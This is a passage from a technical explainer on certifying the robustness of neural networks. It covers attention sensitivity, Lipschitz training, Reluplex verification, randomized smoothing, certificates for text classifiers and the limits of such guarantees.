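The proof is easy to follow with one number per token. Let attention give token j a weight proportional to exp(a·xᵢxⱼ) when it calculates the new value for token i, where a is fixed by training. If xᵢ is 0, all N tokens get equal weight, and the new value is their plain average. A slight increase in xᵢ shifts weight towards the tokens with large positive values. At xᵢ = 0, the new value changes at the rate

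a·Var(x) + 1/N,

where Var(x) is the variance of the token values. For three tokens with values 0, 10 and −10 and a = 1, this rate is 67. If the values are 0, 100 and −100, it is 6,667. The rate has no upper limit because the tokens can be as far apart as one likes.

Attention can be very sensitive to small input changes because it multiplies token values together before the softmax. The softmax itself does not cause this, since Luo and colleagues show that its Lipschitz constant is only ½. Normalization has a similar weakness when the typical size of a token's numbers is close to zero.

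In practice, a language model's inputs are bounded. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) points out that the set of possible inputs is finite, so attention does have a Lipschitz constant on it. But that constant depends on how large the inputs can get, and it may be too large to be useful.

Kim and colleagues also designed a form of attention whose weights depend on the distance between tokens instead of their product. It has a Lipschitz constant for inputs of any size, but their upper bound on that constant grows slightly faster than the square root of the number of tokens, so this kind of guarantee gets weaker as the prompt gets longer. Jaca and colleagues measured similar square-root growth in the greatest stretching of ordinary attention blocks.

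### Training for lower sensitivity

Engineers can also design a network to have a small Lipschitz constant. If every weight matrix is orthogonal and the activation functions never increase the distance between two inputs, the product of the layer constants is 1 at any depth, and the certified radius is m/√2. This constraint limits which functions the network can represent.

A less rigid method changes the training objective. Luo and colleagues describe how Tsuzuku and colleagues (2018) add √2·cK to the logits of all the wrong classes during training, where c is the radius they want to certify. The network then gets a low loss only if the correct class's logit is far enough above the others that no input change of size c can alter the prediction.

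How smooth a network can be also depends on its size. In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021), Bubeck and Sellke consider a network with p adjustable weights that fits n noisy training examples, each a list of d numbers, more closely than the noise should allow. For a broad class of data, they proved that its Lipschitz constant is at least about

√(nd/p),

apart from constant and logarithmic factors. With a million examples of 1,000 numbers each, the formula gives about 10 for a network with 10 million weights and about 1 for one with a billion. Fitting the data smoothly can thus take far more weights than fitting it at all. But the law gives only a lower limit on K, so a larger network may still be very sensitive.

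In *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs*, Kuehn and Wöhrer (2026) tried to reduce sensitivity by penalizing finite-time Lyapunov exponents during training. A neural ODE is a continuous-depth network in which a differential equation moves the state from input to output. They trained their networks to separate two interlocking crescents of points in a plane. As in Storm and colleagues' classifiers, the exponents were highest along the decision boundary.

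The penalty applied when the largest exponent over the first T₁ of the motion's 10 units of time exceeded a small threshold. When T₁ was 10, the exponents fell almost everywhere, but the boundary hardly changed, because the final linear layer amplified the smaller differences. If the motion stretches differences half as much and the final layer twice as much, neither the margin m nor K changes, so m/(√2·K) stays the same and the network gains no protection.

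Penalizing only the first 2 units had more effect. The network still separated the classes, but the zone of low-confidence predictions between them widened, so a point just across the boundary was less likely to get a confident wrong answer. The early penalty also took less computation, which grows with the square of T₁. In a second network, which applied five simple motions one after another, penalizing the first 6 units had a similar effect.

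Kuehn and Wöhrer conclude that the method makes networks more robust to attack. Their evidence is a visual comparison of boundaries in two dimensions, and they do not certify a radius for any input. Penalizing exponents at the training points gives no bound between those points. The experiments are still useful because they show that it matters where in the network the stretching occurs, which a single exponent for the whole pass would not show.

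### Exact verification

A verifier can sometimes determine, without using K, whether any input in a given set produces a forbidden output. It considers each possible combination of ReLU units that pass their input on and units that return zero. The network is linear within each of these cases, so standard software can check whether the case contains an input that produces a forbidden output. If the software finds no such input in any of the cases, every input in the set produces an allowed output.

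The number of cases is the problem, because n units can produce up to 2ⁿ of them, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units. Katz and colleagues reduced the work with an algorithm called Reluplex, which extends the simplex method for linear problems. Reluplex starts with values that may violate some of the ReLU rules and corrects them step by step. It splits the problem into two cases for a unit only when these corrections are not enough, and it can ignore many units.

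The researchers tested their verification method on 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLU units, took in the speeds and courses of two aircraft, and recommended a turn or no action. The researchers proved, for example, that the networks would always report no conflict if the other aircraft was far enough away. They also proved that, for certain inputs, no small change would alter the advice. The proofs about distant aircraft cover a range of situations, whereas a certified radius usually covers only the inputs close to one particular input.

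No known method is fast for every ReLU network. Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete by showing that networks can encode logic puzzles. Take the condition "A or B or not C", and let a, b and c be 1 for true and 0 for false. The expression

y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (a + b + (1 − c)))

is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not, and one ReLU unit is enough to calculate it. A network can calculate such a y for each of n conditions and add them up. Its output can reach n only if some choice of true and false satisfies all the conditions at once. (A few more ReLU units keep the inputs close to 0 or 1.) Anyone who could quickly determine which outputs a ReLU network can produce could therefore solve every puzzle of this kind, and computer scientists know no method that does so without taking exponential time in the worst case.

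The result concerns the hardest networks, so a particular network may be easy to verify. It also reflects the fact that a tester can confirm a harmful input just by running the network on it, while a proof that none exists may have to cover an enormous number of cases.

Faster methods give looser bounds. Some carry a range of possible values through the network layer by layer. For x between −1 and 1, both hidden units of ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) lie between 0 and 1, so the computed bounds on the output are 0 and 2. The true maximum is 1, because the two units are never positive at the same time. If the safety limit were 1.5, the method could not certify the network, even though it is safe.

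In 2019, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter wrote that exact methods could handle networks of up to about 100,000 units, and only if the networks had been trained in a way that restricted what they could represent. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the Reluplex approach to convolutional networks, a common type for images. In their review, Luo and colleagues still describe the exact calculation of local Lipschitz constants as limited to small networks, and list transformers among the open challenges. Transformers are difficult partly because of their size and partly because attention multiplies quantities that all depend on the input, so a transformer cannot be divided into a finite number of linear cases as a ReLU network can.

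### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing uses the network to build a new classifier instead of analysing the network itself. Given any classifier f, the smoothed classifier g makes many copies of the input, adds fresh Gaussian noise to each, runs f on them and returns the most common answer. The noise added to each number in the input has standard deviation σ (which no longer stands for a singular value).

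Suppose there are two classes, and f returns class A for a share p_A of the noisy copies of an input x. If an attacker moves x by a distance r in some direction, the noisy copies move with it, and g still returns A if f returns A for more than half of the moved copies.

The proof by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter looks for the worst possible f, the one for which the share of A falls most. Moving the cloud of noisy copies makes points ahead of x more likely and points behind it less likely, and the ratio of the new probability to the old rises steadily in the direction of the move. The worst f therefore returns A only for the points furthest behind. Its boundary is a flat surface at right angles to the move, at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p_A) ahead of x, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian number. After the move, the boundary is closer by r, and the share of A is

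Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ).

This is above one half as long as

r < σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

For σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p_A) is about 2.33, and the certified radius is 1.16. With more than two classes, the same radius holds if p_A is above one half. It is the largest radius provable from p_A alone, because the worst f with that p_A fails just beyond it.

The proof assumes nothing about f, which could be extremely sensitive or even random. The share p_A is a frequency, so a tester can estimate it by sampling, and the theorem turns that estimate into a bound that holds for every change within the radius. This works because g averages over noise that is much larger than the attacker's change, so a harmful direction that is rare among random ones has little effect on the average. Smoothing in effect creates a Lipschitz bound, because moving the input by one unit can change Φ⁻¹(p_A) by at most 1/σ.

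Smoothing reduces accuracy because f has to classify very noisy inputs. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter tested it on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The table gives approximate results for the best noise level at each radius.

| Certified radius | Correct on the original images | Correct for every change within the radius | Noise σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
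| 1 | 57% | 37% | 0.5 |
| 2 | 57% | 19% | 0.5 |
| 3 | 44% | 12% | 1 |

At a radius of 1, an attacker can change one pixel from black to white, or 1,000 pixels by 8 brightness levels each. The percentages in the third column are minimums, because an image without a certificate may still be safe.

Smoothing also takes many runs. If all 1,000 noisy copies are classified as A, p_A is at least 0.993 with 99.9 per cent confidence, and the certified radius for σ = 0.5 is 1.23. If 100,000 copies all agree, the radius rises only to 1.91. The guarantee applies to g, not f, so a company that certifies g but deploys f to save computing time has no guarantee.

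### Certificates for text

Gaussian noise makes little sense for words, so certificates for text use the number of edits instead. Luo and colleagues describe LipsLev, a 2024 method that limits how much a text classifier's scores can change for each character inserted, deleted or replaced. The margin between the top two scores determines how many edits are guaranteed not to change the predicted class. But the method is for convolutional classifiers, not transformers.

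Smoothing can work with any language model that sorts texts into classes. One version hides most of the words at random. Suppose a text has n words and each random copy keeps s of them. If an attacker changes d words, a copy stays exactly the same unless it keeps at least one of them, which happens with probability

Δ = 1 − C(n − d, s)/C(n, s),

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s words from n. The share of copies that give answer A can therefore fall by at most Δ. With two classes, the answer is safe if p_A − Δ is above one half.

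In a 50-word example, the model gives the same answer on 98 per cent of the copies. If each copy keeps 5 words, Δ is 0.42 for five changed words and 0.49 for six, so the certificate covers any five changes. If each copy keeps 25 words, Δ is already 0.5 for a single change, and no certificate is possible. The method protects against several changes only if the model can classify the text from a small fraction of its words.

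Wang and colleagues try to preserve more of the meaning. They first have a language model shorten the text to its most important words. In each copy, they replace some words with synonyms instead of hiding them, and they discard copies whose meaning seems to have changed. They report larger certified radii and less computation than with earlier methods, on tasks that include school maths problems and defence against jailbreaks.

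However, these steps weaken the guarantee. The certified radius applies to the shortened text, and editing the original could change which words are kept. Synonyms are a more basic problem. A hidden word cannot influence the answer, but a synonym depends on the word it replaces, so an attacker who changes that word may change the synonym too. The bound of Wang and colleagues multiplies Δ by a factor between 0 and 1 for the stability of the replacements, which can only tighten the bound and so does not allow for this extra influence. Without further assumptions about the replacements, the number of certified changes is an estimate rather than a proven figure. Even when words are hidden rather than replaced, the guarantee holds only with a chosen level of confidence, because the tester estimates p_A from a sample.

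Generated text is harder to certify than a predicted class because one changed token affects all later ones. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) describes this difficulty for attacks on the training data, but it also applies to changed prompts. If a method could certify each token of a 200-token answer with an independent probability of 99 per cent, it would certify the whole answer only about 13 per cent of the time.

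Requiring identical text is also too strict, because many different answers may be acceptable. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* therefore certifies that an attack cannot produce a particular harmful output, for single tokens, phrases or several turns of a conversation. For changes to the prompt, another option is to smooth the final decision. The smoothing theorem allows any function f, so f could include a long chain of reasoning and the step that extracts the answer, but each noisy copy of the prompt would then need a complete run of the model.

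### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate guarantees that the answer stays the same, not that it is right, and some small input changes should change the answer. Replacing "not" with "severely" in "The patient is not allergic to penicillin" reverses the meaning. A classifier with a certified radius of one word must give both sentences the same answer, so if it is deciding whether to prescribe penicillin, it is wrong on one of them. A larger certified radius is therefore not always better.

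An ordinary paraphrase may change most of the words and fall far outside the certified radius. Edit distance is a reasonable measure of typing errors but a poor measure of meaning, and a certificate's relevance is limited by the distance it uses. Statistical audits are still necessary for changes of meaning or style.

Most certificates also cover only one input at a time. If a classifier has a certified radius of at least 0.5 on 49 per cent of test images, about half of new images should also have a radius that large, but finding out which ones requires running the certification on each image. The prediction is statistical and holds only if the new images are similar to the test images.

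Finally, most proofs describe exact arithmetic, while the deployed program rounds. Suppose rounding can shift each logit by up to e. The margin that the tester measures may be too large by 2e, and rounding may take another 2e off the margin at the changed input. The certified radius is then only

(m − 4e)/(√2·K).

Du and colleagues estimated a typical shift of 0.026 between two 16-bit formats. If e were that size, an input with a margin of 3 would lose about 3 per cent of its radius, and one with a margin of 0.1 would lose all of it. A proof needs the largest possible shift, which may be much bigger than the typical one. Verification software also rounds. Katz and colleagues used floating-point arithmetic in Reluplex for speed, so rounding errors in the verifier could in principle lead to a false proof. Smoothing treats the network's rounding as part of f, but it still assumes exact Gaussian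 noise, which a computer can only approximate.
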